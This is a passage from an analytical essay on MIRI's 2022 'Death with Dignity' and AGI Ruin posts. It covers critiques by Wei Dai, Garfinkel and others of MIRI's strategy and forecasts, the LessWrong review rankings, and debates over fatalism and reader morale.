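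That is a fair criticism of how much MIRI concluded from its failure, but it gives no particular reason to expect an Einstein in time. Someone can accept it and still want a halt, because a halt would give new ideas more time to appear.

### Yudkowsky's remark about popular support

Yudkowsky came closest to admitting a strategic error in an interview recorded the day after the TIME article appeared. The interviewer doubted that governments would agree to a halt and asked why he had written the article. Yudkowsky said he had shared that doubt, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." He added that it seemed foolish and lacking in dignity not even to try saying what ought to be done.

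This belief mattered because campaigning for a halt looks much better if most voters might like the idea, and in 2021 Yudkowsky had advised against putting effort into public alarm. He also doesn't seem to have checked the belief. By his own account, he learned about public opinion from friends, though MIRI could easily have paid for a survey.

But the admission is small, because Yudkowsky said "maybe" and had other reasons for dismissing such a campaign, including his fear of a race between governments. In the same interview he said he still thought everyone was going to die, and that he wanted to say what a saner planet would do in case people were willing to listen. He called human intelligence enhancement one of several "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate attempts that would probably fail.

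It is also hard to know how much harm the mistake did. ChatGPT made the danger much easier to imagine, and campaigning for a ban in 2015 would have meant asking voters to fear a kind of machine that barely existed. A campaign in those years might have found few supporters, though it could have given MIRI experience and contacts that it lacked in 2023. In its communications strategy, MIRI admitted that it was "relatively new to the world of communications and policy" and had probably made some mistakes.

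Yudkowsky also told the interviewer that very few "galaxy brained", or overly clever, ideas had worked out over the last 22 years or so. He didn't say whose ideas he meant, but the period matches MIRI's age at the time.

### Wei Dai's case against building a Friendly AI

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) made the much broader charge that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was bad even if alignment was easy. Wei Dai argued that the plan was to build a Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligent AI with good values that its makers allow to change the world. If Wei Dai is right, the plan can't be defended by saying that nobody then knew how hard alignment was, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy.

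The team would have had to settle deep questions in moral philosophy by itself, against a deadline, and build the answers into the AI. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky was too sure of his answers. If Yudkowsky was the only philosopher on the team, nobody else could catch his mistakes.

Wei Dai also worried about safety problems that are hard to notice or to explain to others. Cryptographers publish proofs that their systems are secure, and others in the field have good reason to look for flaws, yet some widely used systems turned out years later to rest on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have far less protection against such errors on a far harder problem. A careful team would never feel sure enough to switch the AI on, so the plan would achieve nothing, and switching it on anyway would be reckless.

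Even a team that made no technical mistakes would have gained enormous power over everyone else, and most people would have refused to trust it if they had known. Wei Dai thought the plan had also encouraged DeepMind, OpenAI and others to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money.

The argument about hidden problems needs a comparison, because whether switching on an AI is reckless depends on what will happen otherwise. Suppose a team thinks its AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Switching it on raises humanity's chance of survival to 70% if that chance is otherwise 1%, but lowers it to 70% if it is otherwise 80%. This helps MIRI's case if its pessimism was correct. But it also means that a very pessimistic team will accept risks that would horrify other people, and if the team has misjudged the alternative, outsiders who don't know what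 it is doing can't correct it. Wei Dai concluded that the world was lucky MIRI's ideas had fallen so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

### Making people smarter first

Wei Dai had been urging a different plan since 2004, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. He wanted the institute to publicize the dangers of unsafe AI and study human thinking, so that people could raise human intelligence when the technology was ready. He later suggested that cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and that humanity should try to delay serious AI work until they had grown up and could work on the problem.

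The idea had some early support. Wei Dai recalled that Justin Shovelain circulated a document around 2011 arguing for intelligence enhancement first, and told him that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly did. Wei Dai suspected that the idea wasn't pursued because Yudkowsky was so keen on building a Friendly AI directly, but said he had no direct evidence. Another commenter recalled suggesting in recent years that somebody should fund enhancement, and being told that MIRI was surely already doing so. It wasn't, so people may have neglected the idea partly because they thought MIRI was working on it.

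Steven Byrnes, who argued against Wei Dai in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, doubted that more geniuses would help. The geniuses alive today mostly don't work on alignment, and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. If more of them sped up both kinds of work equally, humanity would reach the same disaster sooner. A few thousand geniuses also wouldn't necessarily end up in charge, since millions of people are already smarter than many who run countries and companies.

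Wei Dai's plan also depended on delaying AI for decades, and nobody has shown that this was politically possible. Even if the plan had started in 2011, a child born in 2012 would be only 14 in 2026, too young to be a researcher. The plan therefore carried a large risk of failure too, although its failure would have been much less likely to kill anyone.

MIRI's leaders have moved a long way toward conceding that the earlier plan was wrong. When Yudkowsky and Soares decided that people should become smarter before attempting alignment, they accepted the order of work that Wei Dai had recommended. That decision is better evidence than anything in the 2022 posts that they no longer believed in the old plan. Wei Dai pointed out the shift in a comment on the January 2024 update, recalling that the main disagreement in 2011 had been over MIRI's confidence that it could quickly work out both how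 to build AGI and how to align it.

In the same comment, Wei Dai suspected that MIRI had swung to the opposite extreme and was now too sure that alignment was hard. Wei Dai gave about a 50% chance that humanity would lose most of its future because alignment failed, and about a 50% chance that it would lose it some other way even if alignment succeeded. That makes the total chance of disaster about 75%, which is plenty to justify a pause without assuming that alignment is nearly impossible. Wei Dai also warned that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that MIRI would keep reporting what it believed and that people should trust it less if its predictions failed.

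MIRI did not plan to pursue enhancement itself. One reader pointed to existing proposals for gene editing and asked why MIRI didn't fund them. Another asked whether MIRI would support research on cheaper and faster methods, and was told that it probably made more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do it.

### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

Wei Dai originally wrote in his post that MIRI planned "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". Habryka, a commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, strongly objected. In his experience, the plan was to make technical progress, create a public field that would contribute to it, and help the people who would make important decisions about AGI think more clearly. Wei Dai softened the wording to "world-altering Friendly AI" after talking to him and another commenter, jessicata.

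The early record supports Wei Dai. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the reasoning behind the Singularity Institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter also pointed to writings from 2001 that describe the same goal.

The later record is less clear. One commenter thought that in about 2016 MIRI deliberately switched from designing an AI that would run the world to designing a more limited one that people could correct. The limited AI would do enough science and engineering to stabilize the world while people solved the rest of the problem. Jessicata remembered discussions at MIRI about pivotal acts such as melting all the GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. But she didn't claim that MIRI intended to carry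 out a pivotal act itself, and she said its confidentiality made it hard to tell how much influence it thought it had.

Habryka saw an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and publishing advice for whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway. He also said MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, since an international ban on AI would count as one. Wei Dai answered that different people at MIRI probably had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build something himself and the most influential.

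MIRI clearly intended to build a Friendly AI in its first decade or so. There is much weaker evidence that it still intended to from 2017 to 2020, when it was privately looking for an understandable kind of AI. Wei Dai's argument about secret launches therefore applies best to a plan MIRI held before it had much ability to carry it out.

### The defenses of the old plan

Byrnes, who described his case as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate, accepted most of Wei Dai's complaints. He thought having a small team build a world-changing AI was a terrible plan, but said the argument for it had always been that every other plan was worse. He argued that a large international project would also have to rely on disputed philosophy, might miss hidden problems, and would give a few people great power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first.

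He is right that a list of faults can't settle whether a plan was the best one available. But his defense depends on his belief that building a superintelligence takes good ideas more than computing power, so nobody can prevent it for long. Someone who thinks governments could control the necessary chips has a better alternative, and MIRI now asks governments to control them.

Another commenter thought a team could try to solve alignment and not build the AI if the attempt failed. This commenter had signed a public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without broad scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support, and Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI's old plan seemed to break that rule. The commenter replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it might be right to get there first with an AI that really was aligned. Wei Dai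 thought this reasoning was dangerous, since people tend to believe that they are the careful ones. Wei Dai also would have judged MIRI more kindly if it had said that nobody should build AGI while pursuing its plan, but couldn't remember it doing so before the recent change of strategy.

Habryka defended Yudkowsky's judgment by quoting one of his early papers. Yudkowsky wrote in it that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that if a better way of enhancing them turned up, "I may switch jobs." Habryka gave Wei Dai credit for being right, and agreed that enhancement now looked like a much better bet. But he didn't think Yudkowsky should lose much credit, because Yudkowsky had always allowed a substantial chance that Wei Dai was right.

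The quotation does show that Yudkowsky had considered the alternative. Another commenter added that a person can only work seriously on one or two things, so their choice of project doesn't show how confident they are. That is a reasonable defense of one researcher but a weaker defense of MIRI, which had much of the early field's attention and could have encouraged others to work on enhancement while it worked on AI.

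Habryka also argued that MIRI did what a good research team should do when its project fails. In 2011 the researcher Carl Shulman had predicted that a small, careful team would set high standards of proof and be able to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Habryka thought that MIRI realized after its confidential research that the approach wasn't going to work, so it stopped and turned to something else.

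MIRI deserves credit for dropping its earlier plan, since many organizations continue projects their leaders no longer believe in. But Wei Dai had worried about whether MIRI would refuse to switch on a promising design after years of work, with a competitor close behind. MIRI never faced that choice, because it stopped for having too little to show, and that was a much easier decision.

By the end of the debate, Wei Dai and the commenter who had signed the statement agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about building a Friendly AI. They still disagreed about how overconfident he was, and about how safe an AI must be before a desperate team should run it.

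### MIRI's track record

Critics cited MIRI's record of predictions against both its old plan and its new one. In the comments on the communications strategy, one reader thought that MIRI had made no important, confirmed predictions about AI in 20 years, and that it was premature to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments and analogies. This reader put the chance of extinction from AI below 20% and guessed that several people at MIRI put it above 80%.

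Another reader said Yudkowsky had wrongly expected a small group to write an AI that would improve itself, had mocked neural networks, and had repeatedly played down how much computing power AI would need. The same reader said MIRI's old stories about literal-minded genies had led people to expect that a helpful AI would be hard to make, whereas language models mostly do what people ask. A third reader thought the main worries still held despite these mistakes, because nobody had offered a convincing picture of a good future with AI.

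Clara Collier raised a similar objection when she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine. She wrote that AI had developed completely differently from how Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, but that he and Soares had reached the same conclusions as before. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky's guesses about the design of AI had never been essential to his argument. According to the employee, Yudkowsky thought any sufficiently powerful AI would be hard to make safe, and one that engineers train without understanding would be even harder. The employee also accused Collier of getting basic facts about the book wrong.

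The employee's answer reasonably defends the warning but not the old plan, which depended heavily on what kind of AI people would build. If powerful AI needs enormous computing power, a nonprofit spending $7 million a year could not have built it before the large companies, even with a perfect theory of alignment. And if those companies were going to use neural networks anyway, MIRI would have needed to persuade them to switch to whatever more understandable design it found.

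The discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser showed how hard it is for outsiders to learn from its projects. One reader asked which had succeeded, which had failed for good reasons, how much each had cost, and what the results implied about future work. The employee who had called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing, replied that, in their personal view, the mathematical work on agent foundations had been an obvious success at the time, as was the book. The failed push was an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea that might have been "amazing".

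A project can be a good bet and still fail, but to judge the bet you need to know its cost and its chance of success beforehand, and the employee gave neither. MIRI's internal estimates of whether a project would work were apparently quite accurate, but in earlier published estimates Soares had twice overestimated its progress on error tolerance. The employee concluded that projects need an owner with a clear vision and that smaller, clearer ones succeed more often. MIRI did not want to promise donors specific results because it preferred to try things that nobody else was trying, most of which would fail.

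### The missing account of the AI companies

The January 2024 update describes the history of MIRI's aims in some detail, including its early attempt to speed AI up, but does not discuss how MIRI's people helped the AI companies get started. Wei Dai noted that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Wei Dai had looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for later introducing Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, and found nothing.

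Byrnes thought Wei Dai was conflating MIRI's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with Yudkowsky's decision to give talks and introduce people to investors, when either could have happened without the other. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's founders were racing against MIRI, which they probably expected to fail. But he agreed that Yudkowsky may well have brought superintelligence closer by making it sound important, while also helping to create the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings about the result, but leaned toward thinking that people should hear about a danger to their lives.

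This separates the Friendly AI plan from the harm that publicity may have done, but it doesn't explain the introduction to Thiel. Yudkowsky may have hoped to influence DeepMind, or thought that somebody else would fund it anyway. Either would have been a strategic judgment about how to treat people building AGI, whom MIRI now wants governments to stop. It would help to know whether Yudkowsky thinks the judgment was wrong when he made it, especially as MIRI is again trying to make powerful people take superintelligence seriously.

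## The posts read as an honest reckoning

Many readers who doubted Yudkowsky's odds still admired him for stating them. An honest reckoning with a failing project requires people to say what they really believe, give reasons that others can check, and accept what those beliefs imply for their own plans. A manager who announces that the company is going bankrupt, but won't show anyone the accounts and keeps hiring, has met only the first requirement.

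Yudkowsky said what he believed in both posts, although he made his sincerity needlessly hard to see in April. He gave few reasons for his view in April and many in June. In both posts, he said much less about what his conclusion meant for MIRI.

### Why readers upvoted the April post

One LessWrong reader wrote that seeing the April post get so many upvotes "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". They hadn't enjoyed it and didn't think it would help them or anyone else reduce the danger. They asked people to explain their votes, and many did.

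Several readers valued the candor. One quoted Yudkowsky's view that humanity comes closer to surviving if people can discuss the danger plainly. The same reader had often seen effective altruists adopt hopeful assumptions, reasoning that everyone was doomed otherwise, and thought few people had explained why that was a mistake. Another said Yudkowsky had been holding back his thoughts, and that other people could push back now that he had published them.

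One reader, who put the chance of success at about 30%, upvoted the post despite disagreeing with it. They thought people get closer to the truth when everyone says what they believe, and found it useful to know what Yudkowsky believed. Another reader disagreed with him about half the time, but thought his attitude gave humanity its best chance if he was right and wouldn't kill anyone if he was wrong.

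In the comments, a reader who didn't share Yudkowsky's certainty described something like relief. Giving up the need to believe or pretend that a plan would work was "like falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground". Other people voted out of kindness. One wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug that would actually help, and upvoted the post instead. The post's score is therefore a poor measure of how many people accepted his odds.

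Some readers worried that this candor would put outsiders off. One, who had worked in public relations, said that people outside the community don't much value radical honesty. One commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AGI partly because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and the people around him as "culty". Somebody proposed hiring public relations staff and keeping the most candid discussions private. A critic answered that the staff would be a filter between what people believed and what they said, and that a community that prized honesty could not accept this.

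I think the critic was right about filtering beliefs, but a writer can state an alarming belief honestly and still present it well. Yudkowsky could have given the same odds under a plainer title on 2 April.

### A sincere post on April Fools' Day

Yudkowsky told readers of the April post not to lie, but he made his own words harder to trust by publishing them on 1 April and pretending at the end that they were a joke. One reader took so long to work out whether these were his real thoughts that they hesitated to call the post candid. Bensinger explained which parts were jokes, but only in a comment. A reader told him that a post that joked about which parts were jokes was bound to confuse people.

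Some people thought MIRI had given up. One commenter said that to conclude this, you would have to believe "like four false things at once" and miss Yudkowsky's explanation that dignity meant working to reduce the risk. That is a fair answer to anyone who read the whole post, but probably many more people saw the title than read the whole post.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who agreed that the April Fools' framing was a mistake, assumed Yudkowsky had not expected such a big reaction. If so, he was careless about his audience and wasn't trying to avoid being held to what he wrote. He had already said much the same thing, in the same words, in the chat MIRI published in November 2021, and he published the June list without an April Fools' framing.

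### Whether extreme claims need better reasons

A reader told Bensinger that Yudkowsky's statements had caused confusion and concern. Bensinger suspected the reader wanted stricter standards for gloomy views than for hopeful ones. He replied that high and low values of p(doom) are both "just factual claims about the world", and that an ideal reasoner would be about equally suspicious of both. He didn't want people to censor themselves when their beliefs were alarming.

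The reader answered that the actual complaint was that Yudkowsky, and perhaps others, had been sharing an extreme probability without explaining their reasoning or what had changed their minds. Bensinger had pointed to the 2021 conversations as an attempt to explain, but the reader said they were so long and complicated that even the blogger Scott Alexander had summarized only one.

The log odds from the April post show why both of them had a point. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who starts at 50% needs about 1.2 bits to reach a p(doom) of 70%, but about 6.6 bits to reach 99%. Falling to 1% also takes 6.6 bits, in the other direction. Someone nearly certain of either extinction or survival therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who is only worried. People don't all start at 50%, which is partly why they disagree about who needs more evidence.

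One reader in the upvote thread had already seen a private draft, probably an early version of the June list, in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting doom. They said they would have given several months of their life to read it. They found the April post so opaque that it might have done more harm than good, but strongly upvoted it because nothing better was public yet.

In the preamble to MIRI's June list, Yudkowsky admitted that he had tried several times to organize his reasons well and failed, but thought publishing a poor version was "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the result "the definitive list" of Yudkowsky's rants on the subject. The list answers much of the complaint about missing reasons, since Christiano was able to dispute it point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*,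 which nobody could have done with the April post.

One critic of the June list thought Yudkowsky had skipped the most important step, showing why an imperfect attempt at alignment would lead to disaster in almost every likely design of AGI. The critic admitted to not finishing the list, and so may have missed the argument about evolution, which comes well into it. Another reader, who had been citing the list, later wrote out ten reasons for concern that were more basic, because the list was long and concentrated on particular technical problems.

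Yudkowsky also said little about what had changed his mind. He recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. In the June list, he explained why he thought alignment was hard, but he didn't identify the events since the early 2010s that had made him nearly certain it would fail. Bensinger could say only that he and Soares had gradually become gloomier over the years.

### What Yudkowsky's conclusion meant for MIRI's plans

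MIRI had already acted on some of its pessimism by giving up its main research project in 2020. In an account of its work in 2021 and 2022, it said it should "just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on" when an old idea turned out to be wrong.

But Yudkowsky did not say in either post what MIRI would do next, so readers in 2022 couldn't tell what his conclusion would change there. This doesn't make him dishonest, since people often realize that a plan has failed before they have another one.

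Outsiders also couldn't see what MIRI had learned. In a later discussion, one commenter said that MIRI had mainly changed its manner, becoming less willing after 2022 to play along with AI companies and effective altruists and much more willing to criticize them openly. Someone replied that this was not enough unless MIRI had also investigated why being agreeable had once seemed like a good strategy. The first commenter assumed that it had, but in an honest reckoning MIRI would have let outsiders read the results.

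### Whether to trust Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky could be sincere and still be wrong. One person in the upvote thread wrote that they considered most likely whatever future Yudkowsky and MIRI did, because his reasoning had always seemed so good. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried about this kind of deference. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time thinking about AI risk. He wrote most of it after the April post and published it on 19 June, the same day as Christiano's reply to the June list.

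Garfinkel agreed that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky had often warned against deference. But he thought Yudkowsky often made dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help build it.

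Garfinkel's next example was Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team could write a self-improving AI without much computing power, which he defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and both turned out to be central to later progress. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

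Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support even a 50% chance of doom, because they relied heavily on AI improving extremely suddenly. Garfinkel's fifth example was that Yudkowsky had overrated "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AIs will behave. He later said he might drop this example because what Yudkowsky had written could be read more favorably.

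Garfinkel's last example bears most directly on whether the posts were a reckoning. Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but mainly to explain why he took so long to start worrying about AI. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly considered what his failed forecasts implied about his later ones. That would have been well worth discussing in 2022, when he was again predicting that a new technology would kill everyone.

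Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

Some readers thought the oldest examples were unfair. Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. One commenter compared Garfinkel's method to digging up someone's high-school essay, and said it was possible only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write his opinions down. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organization to deal with it and spend years working there. I think he is right that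 the old forecasts are relevant, since they guided MIRI's work. But the commenter is right that this kind of criticism falls hardest on people who make definite predictions, because critics have less to find in the writing of vaguer people.

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, made a similar point. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get some things wrong, so a mixed record is "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and then give his general outlook a lot of weight. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and other researchers are 10% sure. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight ends up at about 20%. That is only twice the other researchers' figure, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision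 in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the difference could be enormous. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one case in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others, whereas it matters in more than half of cases if the chance of doom from AI is below 50%. The number therefore matters to anyone dividing money between AI and pandemics. Ngo eventually answered that each serious outlook should direct a share of the money, and he put his own confidence in Yudkowsky's at perhaps 15 or 20%.

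Garfinkel later conceded he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved. But he still thought the first person to notice a danger is not necessarily the best judge of its size. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some may be early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

He also thought the reaction to the April post showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. He said the post had no substantial arguments, "although the later one did", and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact. The upvote thread partly supports him, but it also shows that some people upvoted the post while openly rejecting Yudkowsky's odds. That seems sensible to me, because Yudkowsky's arguments are worth studying given his record of finding important ideas early, but his forecasting record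 is a good reason not to adopt his probability.

### How LessWrong ranked the posts

LessWrong users judged both posts again in the site's yearly review, which takes place after people have had time to see how posts hold up. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the site published 5,330 posts in 2022, and 168 of them reached the final vote. Each voter had a budget of 500 points and could mark a post as good (1 point), important (4 points) or extremely important (9 points), or vote against it.

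The June list ranked first, the April post second and Christiano's reply third. Mowshowitz's response to the June list ranked 113th, and a summary of what DeepMind's alignment researchers thought of the list's arguments ranked 116th.

MIRI's June list received three reviews and Christiano's reply received two. Kosoy's review of the reply largely accepted its charge of overconfidence. The ordinary scores were also close, at 905 points for the list and 887 for the reply. Nobody could consistently agree with everything in both, so many voters must have rewarded posts they thought important whether or not they believed them.

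## The posts read as demoralizing fatalism

Some readers accused Yudkowsky of fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Others worried less about what he believed than that his words would make people give up. Either complaint could be true without the other. For example, a doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a treatment slightly improves a small chance of recovery, and the patient may still stop taking it.

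### What Yudkowsky told readers to hope for

The April post does not argue for fatalism. Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so people could earn it only by improving those odds. He wrote that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. He also joked that a person who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred personally.

But he also told readers not to get their hopes up. In the summary at the top, he called survival "unattainable", as a fatalist would, and he predicted that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger.

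Mathematically, a tiny chance is very different from no chance. If one person's career raised humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.1001%, it would save about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, on average, far more than most careers do. A fatalist would say it would save no one. But hardly anyone can feel a difference of one in a million, so a reader told that survival is unattainable may well conclude that there is no point in trying.

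One commenter found the thought of dying soon motivating, and wondered whether to look for ways to prevent the catastrophe instead of working a well-paid job. But they said that if the chance of success were literally 0%, they would "probably go into art".

A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum came much closer to real fatalism. Its author thought a person could be at peace and work hard against doom while knowing nothing they did would make a difference. A LessWrong commenter rejected this kind of thinking and said it was not what Yudkowsky meant by dignity. In the commenter's view, people earn dignity by making survival less improbable, not by going through the motions.

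### AI_WAIFU's refusal

A commenter called AI_WAIFU replied to the April post with "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU didn't dispute the odds, but said that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, no matter how bad they were. The commenter also expected to work less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, represented in the comment by a "catgirl volcano lair", and didn't want to look back on having made dignity the goal if humanity survived.

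The comment also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting his own popular novel, in which a scientifically minded Harry Potter refuses to accept death. Someone objected that Harry is fictional and has magic. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had designed Harry to show how a rational hero should behave, so it was fair to compare Harry's attitude with the post's.

A defender of the post imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. The plan looks worse every year, but the stakes seem too high to give up. This person would do better to admit that time travel won't work and invent something more modest, such as a flying car. The comparison explains why a researcher might drop a hopeless plan, but not why they should describe the new plan as a way of dying.

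Bensinger liked both the post and the reply. He thought following Yudkowsky's advice might make people lose motivation, and following AI_WAIFU's might make them lose touch with reality. He suggested trying different attitudes and keeping whichever worked, and said he would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future. Another reader planned to "go out swinging" even after losing hope, as some people can. Someone replied that, in their experience, most people can't.

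A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that dignity was the wrong target, arguing that if aiming for it led people even slightly away from aiming not to die, they should aim not to die. The reader knew that Yudkowsky's version of dignity closely matched not dying, but didn't think this justified aiming for dignity instead. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would have kept the gloomy odds and probably upset fewer people.

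### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish tried to keep Yudkowsky's plan but change its name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* he borrowed a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a draw that could still win a losing game. A player who will lose next turn unless they draw one of two particular cards, with 40 cards left in the deck, has a 5% chance of drawing one. Playing to avoid an embarrassing defeat won't help them, so they should do whatever lets them win if one of those cards turns up.

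Ladish said his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's. He too warned against betting everything on one clever scheme. He wanted people to spend most of their time looking for outs, for example by searching for new approaches to alignment, finding very talented researchers, or working out how governments could buy time.

He also thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a solution even if the other parts would probably fail. If survival requires four independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, humanity has one chance in 10,000 of surviving. Doubling the chance of any one of them doubles the total, which adds about one bit of dignity by Yudkowsky's own measure, so Yudkowsky would have little reason to object.

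Ladish objected to what the phrase "dying with dignity" suggests. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. It made him picture someone who had peacefully stopped fighting, whereas a card player looking for outs is still trying to win. He also enjoyed thinking about a glorious future and said it helped him get up in the morning. Yudkowsky had told people not to focus their emotions on survival, so the two did disagree about whether someone can keep hoping without starting to believe comfortable falsehoods.

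Several readers doubted that the card game was a good guide. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. One commenter worried that people would play to the outs they could think of and wreck others they hadn't noticed. For example, they might do something drastic to delay AI because they tacitly assumed that nobody else had a better idea. The commenter recommended imagining someone screaming "YOU WILL NEVER KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until it sank in. Another thought that when you don't know your outs, you usually do better to play sensibly and learn more about the game.

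Ladish agreed that outs were hard to find and admitted he didn't know of any. But he said people pursuing dignity had the same difficulty, and he expected that if humanity survived, it would be because some people had found outs and played to them. He was more worried that Yudkowsky's framing would stop people from looking for good plans at all.

The critic who worried about unnoticed outs also feared that the new framing would encourage dangerous plans. Doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

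Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" framing didn't prevent wild ideas. In the comments on the April post, one reader suggested pairing researchers so that one controls an electrode in the other's pleasure center, with free access to methamphetamine and LSD. Another proposed research into time machines. Yudkowsky had spent much of the post warning against desperate schemes, so the framing can do little to stop someone determined to propose one.

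Another reader thought "play to your outs" gave people only the illusion of a strategy, because a hundred people following it without shared leadership would probably do many unrelated things and often work against each other. Someone else defended dignity as a practical way to compare plans. Even if every plan seems to give humanity a 0% chance of survival, a person may still be able to tell which of two is more dignified and choose that one.

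Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, but not that his own framing would suit most people. The argument can't settle much more than that, because it depends on how individuals react to particular words.

### How the April post affected readers

The post badly upset some readers. One commenter said it had brought them to tears and asked MIRI for guidance on coping with it. They guessed, without offering data, that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers suffered badly from thinking about doom. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader who had objected to dignity as a target said the post had given them, and they thought many others, "pretty bad mental health issues for a few months". They said the effects had not entirely gone away and that they now recoiled whenever they saw the word "dignity". Bensinger apologized for the distress and suggested that if Yudkowsky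 and Soares kept using the term, somebody should explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier.

Ladish gives the clearest report of lost motivation. A leading alignment researcher, who is anonymous, had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation. Ladish took this as proof that the problem was real, but he didn't know how large it was. The researcher was complaining about a pattern that went well beyond one post.

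Other readers reacted in the opposite way. One said that the April post and a report on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. They had realized that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't rely on the experts. The LessWrong writer Ruby also reported, in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (13 April 2022), that people were deciding to enter the field and that the site was receiving many more posts about AI. But several AI labs had released impressive results in the same two weeks, so it is hard to say how much of this Yudkowsky caused.

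Enthusiastic posts could distress readers too. One reader of Ruby's guide had followed the subject for a long time but couldn't judge the technical arguments. As far as they could tell, the message on LessWrong was that they were going to die, and that to maximize their dignity they should quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning. Other readers replied that they didn't need a degree or a loan, since there were grants for people who wanted to retrain and plenty of other useful jobs. Another thought Yudkowsky was unusually pessimistic, and blamed much of the gloom on "internet cabin fever" and his cultural influence over LessWrong.

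These are all anecdotes, and people who had no strong reaction had little reason to comment. To find out whether the post lowered morale, researchers would have needed to ask the same people about their mood and career plans before and after reading it.

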